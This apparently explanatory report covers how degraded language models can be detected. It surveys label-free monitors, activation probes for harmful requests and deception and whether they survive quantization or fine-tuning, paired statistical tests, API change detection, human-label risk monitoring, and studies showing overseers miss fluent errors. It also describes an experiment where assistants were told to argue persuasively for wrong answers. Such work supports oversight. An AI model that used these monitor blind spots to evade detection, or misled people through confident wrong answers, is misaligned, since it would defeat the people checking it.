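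A more advanced text monitor could check whether the sentences fit together. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested several such measures in 100-turn conversations that required models to track budgets, stocks and schedules. Coherence was high if consecutive steps in a reply didn't contradict each other, stability if repeated replies to the same prompt resembled each other, and consistency if those replies gave the same answer. The table shows the averages for GPT-4o-mini, the only model for which Şenol could compute all the measures throughout.

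| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

By the end, the model was nearly always wrong, but its replies were more alike and almost as coherent as before. The cause was the growing conversation history, not damage to the weights, which never changed. When Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 averaged 0.65 instead of 0.09. A model can reason from a wrong stock count in its history without contradicting itself.

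The study therefore shows that answers can be coherent without being accurate, but it does not show this for damaged models. Something similar seems likely when damage replaces one fact with another. If pruning makes Sydney a model's most likely answer, the model may give that answer every time, and comparing its replies would not reveal the error.

Şenol also calculated how large a drop in accuracy a monitor could detect even if it knew which answers were right. To catch a drop 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the drop δ has to satisfy

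$$\delta \ge \frac{1.64\,\sigma_0 + 0.84\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of answers in the sample, and σ₀ and σ₁ measure the random variation in single answers before and after the drop. For a model that starts at 80% accuracy, 20 answers are enough to detect a drop of about 24 percentage points, and 360 answers are enough to detect a drop of about 5. A label-free signal that only partly tracks accuracy would need more answers, so pooling many users' conversations is more promising than monitoring one.

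Another language model might detect signs of damage that simple text measures miss. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained a 16-bit model to recognize text from its own quantized versions. (Anosognosia is a patient's unawareness of their own illness.) The model failed when judging a single text. Given two texts, it picked out the 4-bit version more often than chance, but it couldn't distinguish 8 bits from 16. Rounding to 8 bits usually does little harm, so there may have been nothing to detect. The 4-bit result suggests that mild damage leaves a faint trace in the text that is hard to detect without an intact version for comparison.

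### Estimating how much a model has lost

Wang and Bagci ran the most direct test of label-free signals in damaged language models. They tested whether three signals could predict content loss, the share of a model's above-chance accuracy lost to damage, measured when the model chose answers from a list or wrote bare answers.

| Signal | What it measures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Template failures | Rise in how often the model breaks the template when told to write an answer twice | 0.383 |
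| Perplexity | Relative rise in the log of perplexity on a fixed probe text | −0.880 |
| Divergence | Distance between the damaged and intact models' token probabilities on the same text | −0.153 |

The usual formula for this kind of divergence, called Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where p is one model's probability for token i and q is the other's. If the two models agree on every token, D is 0. In the first worked example, where damage moved Canberra from 86.7% to 36.6% and put Sydney ahead, the divergence is about 0.54 with the intact model as p.

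For each signal, the researchers took seven of their eight models and fitted a curve that converts the signal into content loss. The curve could rise or stay level but never fall. They then used it to predict the content loss of the eighth model, and repeated this until every model had been the one left out. The test covered 547 damaged conditions in which the model had lost at most half of its content. R² compares the prediction errors with those from simply guessing the average loss every time:

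$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here y is the true loss, ŷ the predicted loss and ȳ the average loss. Perfect predictions give 1, guessing the average gives 0, and anything worse than that gives a negative value. For perplexity, the total squared error was 1.88 times that from guessing the average.

Wang and Bagci preregistered a prediction that template failures would reach an R² of at least 0.5 and beat both other signals by at least 0.10. Template failures beat the other signals easily but reached only 0.383, so the prediction failed. At that R², the typical error is only about a fifth smaller than it would be from always guessing the average.

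A signal can contain information even when its R² is negative. Suppose three versions of a model have lost 10, 20 and 30% of their content, and a curve fitted to other models predicts losses of 30, 40 and 50%. The predictions rank the versions correctly, but R² is −5 because each prediction is 20 points too high. Something like this could have happened with perplexity if the same rise in perplexity accompanies a small loss in one model and a large loss in another.

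The test was therefore harder than the task many operators face. A monitor had to estimate how much content an unfamiliar model had lost, whereas a company that watches one model may only need to know whether it has changed since yesterday. Divergence suits this purpose because it should stay near zero until the weights or the calculation change. Template failures might also give an early warning. Writing an answer twice is the most fragile of the four formats, so failures would rise steeply under mild damage and rise little further under heavier damage. That may be one reason they measure the amount of loss poorly. Repair fine-tuning could also restore the template without restoring the facts.

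Wang and Bagci conclude that detecting degradation in a deployed model "requires labelled checks or human oversight". The test doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covered only three signals and didn't examine whether any of them could reveal a change within a single model. Even if one did, the change wouldn't necessarily be harmful. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out that even theoretically lossless changes to how a model runs can alter its text through tiny numerical errors, and they propose a test for harm that uses known answers.

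In medical imaging, comparing a model with its intact version has given more encouraging results. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) describes four image classifiers used to detect cancer in mammograms. The researchers rounded the models' numbers to 8 bits and measured how much each model's output changed. For all four designs, large changes helped identify unreliable predictions without any labels. The method suits planned compression, because the engineer still has the original model. It may be harder to apply to a chatbot, because an answer can be worded completely differently and still be right.

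### Estimating accuracy from probabilities

If no intact model is available for comparison, a monitor can look at how uncertain the model is as it writes. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, used entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

They computed it at every step of an answer from the 20 most probable tokens, which many commercial services reveal. A small classifier then used the average, the peak and other summaries of these values to estimate the chance that the answer was right. Averaging these estimates over a batch gives an estimate of the model's accuracy. The classifier needs labelled answers only during its own training.

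The researchers trained the classifier on one easy and one very hard set of maths problems, then used it to estimate the accuracy of intact models on eight other sets of maths and science questions. For eight of nine models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.90 with true accuracy and were off by 3 to 13 percentage points on average. Estimates for a batch of answers could be accurate even when the classifier could barely tell whether individual answers were right, because many of its errors cancelled out. On open-ended chat, where another language model graded the replies, the estimates followed the grades closely for only four of the nine models.

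Memoli Buffa and Del Corro didn't test any model before and after damage. Their method relies on a stable relationship between entropy and accuracy, which damage could change. If an intact model gets 80% of its low-entropy answers right and a damaged version gets only 60%, a classifier trained on the intact model would still estimate 80%. Wang and Bagci's finding that confidence falls more slowly than accuracy suggests that the monitor would tend to err in this direction, detecting only part of the decline. If damage also lowers AUC, entropy will be less useful for identifying individual wrong answers.

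Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining the monitor when the way a company runs the model changes. An engineer can do this after planned compression, given a new set of labelled answers, but nobody knows when to do it after a silent hardware fault.

Disagreement between versions of a prediction is another possible warning sign. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained classifiers whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores instead of a single set. Their monitor, D3M, draws many alternative predictions from that range and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the main prediction. It raises an alarm if this rate is higher than in 90% of samples of normal data.

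The researchers tested D3M on data changes known to make classifiers less accurate, such as tissue images from a different hospital. With 50 unlabelled examples, it detected the problem 99% of the time for the tissue images, 74% for everyday photographs and 69% for heart disease records, though the last figure varied widely between runs. It also raised few false alarms on hospital records that changed over time without making the predictions much worse, which is an advantage over the many simpler monitors that react to any change in the data.

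But Nguyen and colleagues changed the data and left the model intact, and they didn't test language models. Damage may be harder for D3M to detect, because all its alternative predictions depend on the same earlier layers. If pruning those layers makes a rock crab look like a fiddler crab, the alternative predictions may all be the same wrong label. Running the same input through separately stored copies of the model would avoid this problem for hardware faults, but not for compression that affects every copy.

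### Watching the activations

Some companies monitor a language model's activations to detect harmful requests or deception. The monitor is often a linear probe, which multiplies each number in one layer's output by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total might mean the user is asking for something dangerous. Engineers train the probe on one version of the model, so changing the model could make the probe unreliable.

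*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this with two models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan trained probes on the original models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse, then left the probes unchanged while quantizing or fine-tuning the models. A probe's AUC measures how well it separates, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows how often the AUC fell by at least 0.05, and how often it ended up below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

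| Change to the model | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with small added weight tables (LoRA) | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same fine-tuning on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The quantization result covers 840 combinations of model, probe, layer and method, so it is fairly reliable for ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit rounding in these two models. Duan didn't test pruning, layer removal, hardware faults or more extreme quantization.

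This is good news for safety monitors, but it doesn't show that probes can detect damage. If a probe for harmful requests gives nearly the same readings before and after quantization, those readings can't be used to tell that the model was quantized. Duan didn't measure how many facts the quantized models lost. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a Llama model quantized with 4-bit GPTQ lost 22% of the PopQA answers it had given correctly before, so stable probe readings don't mean that a model's knowledge is intact.

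Engineers often fine-tune a model to repair it after pruning, so the fine-tuning result also matters for damaged models. Probes that still work after compression may then fail because of the repair. Duan found that the information usually remained in the activations, but in a different pattern. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same texts through the original and updated models and fitting a conversion from the new activations back to the old ones. In a smaller set of tests, this fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. The same paired activations could in principle show how far damage has moved a model from its original state, but Duan used them only to repair probes. Like divergence, such a measure would require an intact copy, and someone would still have to find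 out how many lost answers a given amount of movement corresponds to.

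## How can tests with known answers prove that a model has got worse?

Questions with known answers directly measure how many correct answers a model has lost, whereas a label-free monitor may show only that the model has changed. But scores also vary slightly by chance, so a small drop may mean nothing. To account for this, Kübler and colleagues give the intact and compressed models the same questions and compare their answers one by one.

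### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose an intact model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right and its compressed copy gets 480. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, chance alone would produce a drop of 2 percentage points or more about 19% of the time, so an engineer would probably dismiss the drop.

But both models answered the same questions. Say 60 answers went from right to wrong, 40 went from wrong to right, and the other 900 stayed right or stayed wrong. If compression did no harm, each of the 100 flips was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 60 or more heads in 100 tosses is only about 3%. With b flips from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the exact one-sided test gives

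$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c}\binom{b+c}{k}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

This is a one-sided version of a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, which means it tests only for a decline.

The 900 unchanged answers don't appear in the formula. They add cost but no evidence, as the ratio of signal to noise also shows:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \delta\sqrt{N/f}$$

Here δ is the drop in accuracy, N is the number of questions and f is the share that flip. With all 1,000 questions, δ is 0.02 and f is 0.1, so the ratio is 2. With only the 100 flipped questions, δ is 0.2 and f is 1, and the ratio is still 2.

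An engineer can guess in advance which questions will flip, though not with certainty. Kübler and colleagues ran an intact Llama model with 8 billion parameters ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. The model was right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 questions. Dropping questions of this kind nearly halved the test, but the shorter version still contained 86 to 89% of the flips that two kinds of quantization caused. This selection favours questions that a slight disturbance can flip, so it may leave out questions about facts that only heavier damage would destroy.

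The ratio also shows how large a test has to be. An engineer needs about 1,500 questions to catch a 2-point drop 80% of the time when 10% of answers flip. The 1,000-question test in the example would miss such a drop more than a third of the time.

Without pairing, the test would need about five times as many questions at 50% accuracy. Pairing saves fewer questions when the two models are less alike. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of different models from a public leaderboard and found that a formula for unpaired scores typically required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test. Even the full MMLU-Pro benchmark had too few questions to reliably detect gaps the size of those between four of the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. That number rose to six after accounting for the tendency of results on questions about the same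 subject to be correlated.

### Answers that change without damage

Kübler and colleagues tested several versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The table shows five of them.

| Change to the model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same command run again) | 163 | 168 | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Different type of graphics processor | 327 | 363 | +0.14 | 0.92 |
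| 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and stored results | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Between 1.3 and 2.8% of answers flipped under changes that in theory should make no difference, even though the model always picked the most probable token. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and which other requests the processor handles at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference is enough to change the answer.

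Nearly all the flips in the plain rerun came from maths problems with long written solutions, where one different token can alter everything after it. Kübler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which supposedly harmless changes shifted reasoning models' accuracy by up to 9%.

The share of flips is therefore a poor measure of harm. The third and fourth versions in the table had similar shares, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the fourth got worse.

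The smallest drop in pooled accuracy that Kübler and colleagues highlight as significant was 0.3 points, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama with 8-bit attention. In that model, 453 answers flipped from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right, giving a p-value of 0.025. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they ran three versions of their test on each model and counted it as degraded if any of them gave a p-value below 0.05. In theory, that allows a false alarm rate of up to 15%. They also tested 17 model versions, so one or two chance findings would be unsurprising.

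One of the three tests uses the benchmark with the strongest evidence of harm and corrects for having selected it. This can reveal damage that doesn't show up in the average. When the researchers rounded only the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model to 8 bits, its overall accuracy fell by 0.11 points, but on a set of hard science questions, 17 answers went from right to wrong and 4 went from wrong to right.

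The test can also catch faults outside the weights. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 57% to 18%. When the researchers spot-checked the same weights in other software, the drop was much smaller, so they suspect a bug in the program that ran the model.

### What this means for counts of lost knowledge

Counts of lost knowledge leave out the answers that go from wrong to right. By that measure, the FP8 version in the table lost 10% of the answers the intact model had right, but its accuracy didn't fall. The 4-bit version lost 17%, but its net loss was only 4% because it also gained some correct answers.

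Wu and colleagues' loss rates for PopQA need the same check, since the original model may have only narrowly got some of the lost answers right. Counting the answers that changed from wrong to right would help show how many.

The net figure can also understate real losses, because a model that has forgotten a fact will sometimes guess right on a multiple-choice test, and those lucky guesses are subtracted from the total. It is safest to report both kinds of flip, right to wrong and wrong to right, along with the same two counts for a change that should be harmless.

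Some of a damaged model's new errors will be answers that flipped by chance. These are likely to read normally, so including them when counting the errors a reader could spot makes damage look harder to see than it is. Researchers can instead count only questions that the intact model answers correctly on several runs under slightly different conditions.

### Choosing questions that damage can reach

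A damaged model can pass a fixed set of easy questions, because common knowledge tends to survive longest. Suppose compression removes 1% of the common facts stored in a model and 30% of the rare ones. On 200 questions about common facts, the model loses about two correct answers, and two changes in the same direction give a p of 0.25. On 200 questions about rare facts, of which the intact model gets 100 right, it loses about 30. Even if it gets five of the other 100 right by luck, p is about 0.00001.

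Wang and Bagci recommend directly measuring the loss of rare answers in fields where those answers matter, such as diagnosing uncommon diseases, though they didn't test any medical decisions.

A test shouldn't consist only of questions about rare facts, because the kind of task matters more than the rarity of the answer. Across all the damage Wang and Bagci applied, models kept on average 17 percentage points less of their ability on the rarest quarter of answers than on the most common quarter. The gap between the most fragile quarter of tasks and the sturdiest was 33 points. A good test might therefore include sums with several numbers and exam questions as well as obscure facts.

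The answer format made an even bigger difference, at 42 points, but much of that came from models failing to follow the template. When models had lost about half their score on a task that required writing the answer twice, the loss measured by strict marking was 2.0 to 2.3 times the loss measured by content alone. A test of knowledge should use bare answers, or at least record template failures separately.

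An engineer with access to the weights could also find fragile facts by damaging a spare copy of the model at random and noting which facts it loses first. Those facts should suggest good test questions, because random damage tends to destroy the same facts as compression. Wang and Bagci didn't build such a test.

Keeping only questions that the intact model has just answered correctly would bias the test, because every flip would then go from right to wrong. In the plain rerun, this would leave the 163 right-to-wrong flips but remove all 168 wrong-to-right flips, and the paired test would show overwhelming evidence of harm in a model that nobody had changed. Engineers can avoid this by choosing questions whose answers are rare and keeping those the intact model gets wrong.

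*KBF* (2026) describes a related way to choose questions, designed to check which model a company is running. It uses facts near the edge of what a model knows, including ones it gets wrong in the same way every time, and screens out questions whose answers vary between ordinary settings. That should reduce the number of answers that flip when the model is undamaged. But a change in a repeatable wrong answer doesn't show that the model is worse, only that it is different.

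### Has the model behind the service changed?

People who use a model over the internet can't inspect its weights and may not know if the company has quantized it. They can save its answers and run a paired test against them later, but asking thousands of questions every hour is expensive, so several research groups have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average ten replies from before and ten from after a possible change, then calculate the typical gap:

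$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

For each of the n tokens, ā and b̄ are its average log-probabilities before and after. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, a program repeatedly shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups and recalculates S.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the services they checked return log-probabilities. Their method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the output text. It uses "border inputs", short prompts for which the model's two most probable next tokens are practically tied. Even with randomness turned off in the settings, tiny rounding differences make the model sometimes give one token and sometimes the other. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, so the model gives the same token every time. An unchanged model can also repeat a token by chance.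 If the two tokens are equally likely, it will give the same one three times in a row in a quarter of cases, but it will do this on each of five such prompts only about once in a thousand.

Both studies tested their methods on small open models that they had fine-tuned, pruned or disturbed with noise to varying degrees. AUC in the table measures how well each method separates changed models from unchanged ones. The costs are for hourly sampling at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

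| Study | Method | Cost per year | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Log-probabilities of one token | $0.14 | 0.915 |
| 2025 | 100 algebra questions | $332 | 0.878 |
| 2025 | Comparing samples of longer replies | $146 | 0.670 |
| 2026 | Border inputs | $2.20 | 0.90 |
| 2026 | Comparing samples of longer replies, without randomness | $67 | 0.88 |

The two studies used different models and changes, so their AUCs aren't directly comparable. The $0.14 also pays for just one request an hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours, while $2.20 pays for a complete check every hour.

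Border inputs also work on many commercial services. The researchers found at least one for 78% of 131 services. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and detected lasting changes in eight. Together AI had publicly announced one of these changes, in which it replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that border inputs may have to be found again after each change, and uses a fixed set of prompts instead.

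A newer method checks whether resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models, are secretly using a cheaper one. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) send five simple prompts, such as a request to pick a letter, number or colour, 50 times each. They compare how often each answer appears with how often it appeared in 1,000 earlier replies per prompt from a trusted source. Each audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048, and for the four models in their cost analysis, more than 99.5% of the decisions were correct. However, those tests replaced the model with an entirely different one, and a damaged copy of the same model would probably be harder to detect.

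None of these methods shows that a change has made a model worse. Log-probability tracking could reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, but in Wang and Bagci's most sensitive model, lowering the score on short questions by 5% took more than four times as much random zeroing. Border inputs are sensitive because the model had no real preference between the two tokens, so a switch from one to the other needn't affect any useful answer. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's settings can trigger an alarm even when the model itself is the same, and that their test can't identify the cause. An update that improves the model may also trigger an alarm.

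The absence of an alarm doesn't show that a model is undamaged, either. If the model was already damaged when the customer collected the first replies, its later replies will match them. The cheap detectors are therefore most useful for deciding when to run a paired test, if the customer has saved answers from when the model was known to work well.

### Making a few human labels go further

Saved questions can also miss problems that appear only in what users really ask. To measure accuracy on live traffic, people have to check some of the answers, which is slow and expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the work by having another model label most of the answers and using a few human labels to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

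$$\hat R = \tilde r_U + (r_L - \tilde r_L)$$

r̃_U is the error rate that the labelling model estimates for the answers no human has checked. For the answers that humans did check, r̃_L is the labelling model's estimate and r_L is the true error rate. Suppose the labelling model marks 10% of 1,500 unchecked answers as wrong. On 100 answers that people also checked, it marks 11% as wrong, but 18% are wrong. Its estimate there is 7 points too low, so adding 7 points to the 10% gives an estimated error rate of 17% for all the traffic.

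The monitor raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the average error rate has risen more than a chosen amount above its starting level. It also accounts for repeated checking. A company that ran an ordinary test on fresh questions every day, with a 5% threshold, could expect a false alarm about every 20 days. With this method, the chance of even one false alarm stays below a chosen limit however long the monitoring lasts. The researchers set the default limit at 25%, which is rather high.

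They tested the method on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters that answered exam-style questions, adding one human label and 15 model-made labels at each step. From step 200 they gave it harder questions, and its average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. With human labels alone, the monitor raised an alarm at about step 530. Adding model-made labels brought the alarm forward to about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1, the strongest labelling model. In an image test, a method that used no human labels never raised an alarm. These experiments changed the data rather than damaging the model, but the calculation is the same whatever causes the errors.

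If the labelling model is damaged, the human labels still correct the average. Suppose it has lost the same facts as the chatbot and marks only 2% of answers as wrong when the true rate is 25%. On the answers that people check, the human error rate is about 23 points higher than the model's, and adding this gap to 2% gives an estimate of about 25%. The limit on false alarms also holds, since it doesn't depend on the labelling model's quality. However, the model's labels add almost no information, so the alarm comes later. An improved version of the method gives them less weight when they no longer match the human labels, based on the previous 60 steps.

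Zhang and colleagues also used the monitored model's own confidence to estimate how wrong each answer was. In the image test, this moved the alarm from about step 790 to step 760. It would probably help less if damage made the model overconfident.

An intermittent hardware fault could do more harm, because the correction works only if the labelling model makes the same kinds of mistakes on checked and unchecked answers. If the model handles the two groups on different processors and one processor is faulty, the human labels would correct for the wrong errors, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold. The method also assumes that people check a random sample of the traffic and label it correctly. To catch fluent errors, they have to look up answers even when nothing seems wrong.

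## Would a human overseer notice?

A company can run paired tests on its model, and software can monitor token probabilities, but a human overseer does much of the everyday checking by reading an answer and deciding whether to trust it. The overseer may treat garbled or rambling text as a sign of damage. How useful this sign is depends on how often damaged models write this way and how often intact models do.

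### What an incoherent answer reveals

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of a chatbot's sessions run on a damaged copy of the model. Incoherent text appears in 10% of the damaged sessions and in 0.5% of the healthy ones. Out of 20,000 sessions, 1,000 run on the damaged copy, and 100 of those contain incoherent text. So do 95 of the 19,000 healthy sessions. When an overseer sees incoherent text, the chance that the session is damaged is therefore 100 in 195:

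$$P(\text{damaged}\mid\text{incoherent}) = \frac{0.05\times 0.10}{0.05\times 0.10 + 0.95\times 0.005} \approx 0.51$$

That is about ten times the original 5%, so an incoherent answer is well worth following up. A coherent answer is much less informative. Of the 19,805 coherent sessions, 900 ran on the damaged copy, so a coherent answer only lowers the chance of damage from 5% to about 4.5%.

With other numbers, the sign can be much more useful or nearly worthless. If the damage were heavy enough to garble 90% of sessions, a coherent session would have only a 0.5% chance of coming from a damaged model. The small models that Roll and colleagues tested had symptoms such as repetition almost as often before damage as after it, so seeing a symptom in one of them would raise the chance of damage only from 5% to 5.2%.

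An overseer who watches the same copy for longer learns more, up to a point. In the first example, 20 coherent sessions in a row would lower the chance that the copy is damaged to about 0.7%, if a damaged copy had an independent 10% chance of producing incoherent text in each session. But some kinds of damage may hardly ever garble the text. If half of the damaged copies wrote as coherently as intact ones, the chance would never fall below about 2.6%.

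### How people judge answers that read well

Since most answers are coherent, an overseer also has to catch errors in text that looks normal. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They showed each of 301 people in the United States 40 model answers to exam or trivia questions, with the model's explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The participants couldn't see the model's probabilities, and the researchers told those who got trivia questions not to look up the answers.

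People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing, while the models' own probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The gap may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, which probably made the models' probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

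In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence that gave an answer and a level of certainty but no reasons.

Wording also had a strong effect. People trusted an answer less if it began with "I am not sure", which helps if the model is more likely to be wrong. When Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that matched the wording to the model's probabilities, people's estimates became more accurate. This might help less with a damaged model. If its confidence falls more slowly than its accuracy, as Wang and Bagci's exploratory analysis suggests, it would express doubt too rarely.

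On the exam questions, people also had to choose an answer, and they chose the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, so a vague suspicion wasn't a good enough reason to reject an answer.

People can miss an error even when they could detect it from the text alone. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers to critical-thinking problems, seven of which contained planted errors. The researchers left the reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so a careful reader could see that the conclusion didn't follow. Yet participants correctly judged only about 25% of the short wrong answers, 54% of the medium ones and 31% of the long ones. For answers without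 errors, the figures were 71 to 81%.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may help people find errors. But only seven wrong answers were spread over the three lengths, and the medium ones may have contained more obvious mistakes. The tendency to accept wrong answers is better supported than the effect of length, although 24 people is a small sample.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that compared kinds of error. Each of 800 people saw one item, consisting of an image, a short scenario, and a model's moral judgment with an explanation. Some of the explanations had a planted flaw. People reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those that skipped an important step, and 15.5% of those with no flaw.

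The 66% may be too high for an overseer who has only text, because the participants could check the invented details against the picture. A reader told that Sydney is the capital of Australia has nothing similar to check against. Moral judgments also differ from factual questions because people often disagree about the right verdict.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the explanation used words like "might", 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it sounded certain. These figures seem to include explanations without errors, because people detected about 58% of the actual flaws on average, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms. But the researchers report that the effect was strongest for skipped steps, so confident wording probably hid some errors.

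People who missed a flaw in an explanation rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on a 7-point scale, about the same as people who had read a flawless explanation (3.23). People who caught a flaw rated their trust at 1.99. This suggests that people lower their trust when they notice an error, but a fluent error gives them little reason to.

### Trust without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn that an AI assistant is unreliable after using it repeatedly. People first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability on their own. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, after which they could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the researchers instructed some assistants to always argue for the right answer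 and others to always argue for the wrong one. The fifth conversation measured how much people still relied on the assistant.

| | Persuaded by an assistant that had been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People never learned the correct answer | 38% | 48% |

People soon stopped relying on the bad assistant when they got feedback, but without feedback they showed no sign of distinguishing it from the good one. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive in that case. In most cases, people seem to have trusted the assistant at first and lost trust only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people relied more on AI advisors than on human ones (83% against 65%).

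These assistants only loosely resemble a damaged model. They had instructions to win an argument, which probably made their wrong answers more persuasive than ordinary mistakes. But an assistant that is always wrong should be easier to catch than a damaged model that still gets most questions right. The questions were also hard. People averaged 47% on them in a preliminary test, although each had only two possible answers.

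None of these four experiments varied fluency on its own. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) addresses fluency more directly, reporting that people became worse at recognizing errors as answers grew more plausible and fluent. All of these tests used intact models, with errors that occurred naturally or that researchers planted. They show how people respond to fluent mistakes, but they don't measure how often people would notice that a model was damaged.

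### A comparison that did use compressed models

In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), people compared answers from an intact 103-billion-parameter model with answers from its quantized versions. If quantization made no difference, each quantized version should win half of the comparisons. On a set of difficult prompts, the 4-bit version won 46% in English and about 45% across the four other languages. Its lowest rate was about 42%, in French.

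People did prefer the intact model, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) cites this kind of result as evidence that automatic measures understate the harm compared with human judgment. But the preference appears only over many comparisons. If an overseer saw an answer from each model and always guessed that the worse-seeming one came from the compressed model, a win rate of 45% implies that they would be right about 55% of the time.

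An overseer normally sees one answer without an intact version to compare it with, which makes damage even harder to notice. Even the trained model in *Anosognosia in LLMs* needed a second text for comparison. But the researchers had discarded failed replies beforehand, so the test may have lacked the most obvious signs of damage.

### Stray characters and weaker answers in 2025

Two incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provide evidence from everyday use. Neither changed the model's weights, so the incidents can show how people notice that a model has got worse, but not what pruning or a corrupted weight does to its answers.

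Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude. The first began on August 5, when some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one user could get bad responses throughout a conversation while another got none.

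The second fault, which began on August 25, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. This visibly broke the output, putting Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and syntax errors in some code.

The third fault was in the step that narrows the choice to the most probable next tokens. To save time, the software used an approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the least likely tokens, but the fault could remove the most likely one. In the example with Canberra at 86.7%, Sydney at 11.7% and Melbourne at 1.6%, losing Canberra would leave Sydney with 88% of the remaining probability. The model would then usually write a fluent error, even though its weights and scores still favoured the right answer.

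The fault was also erratic. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

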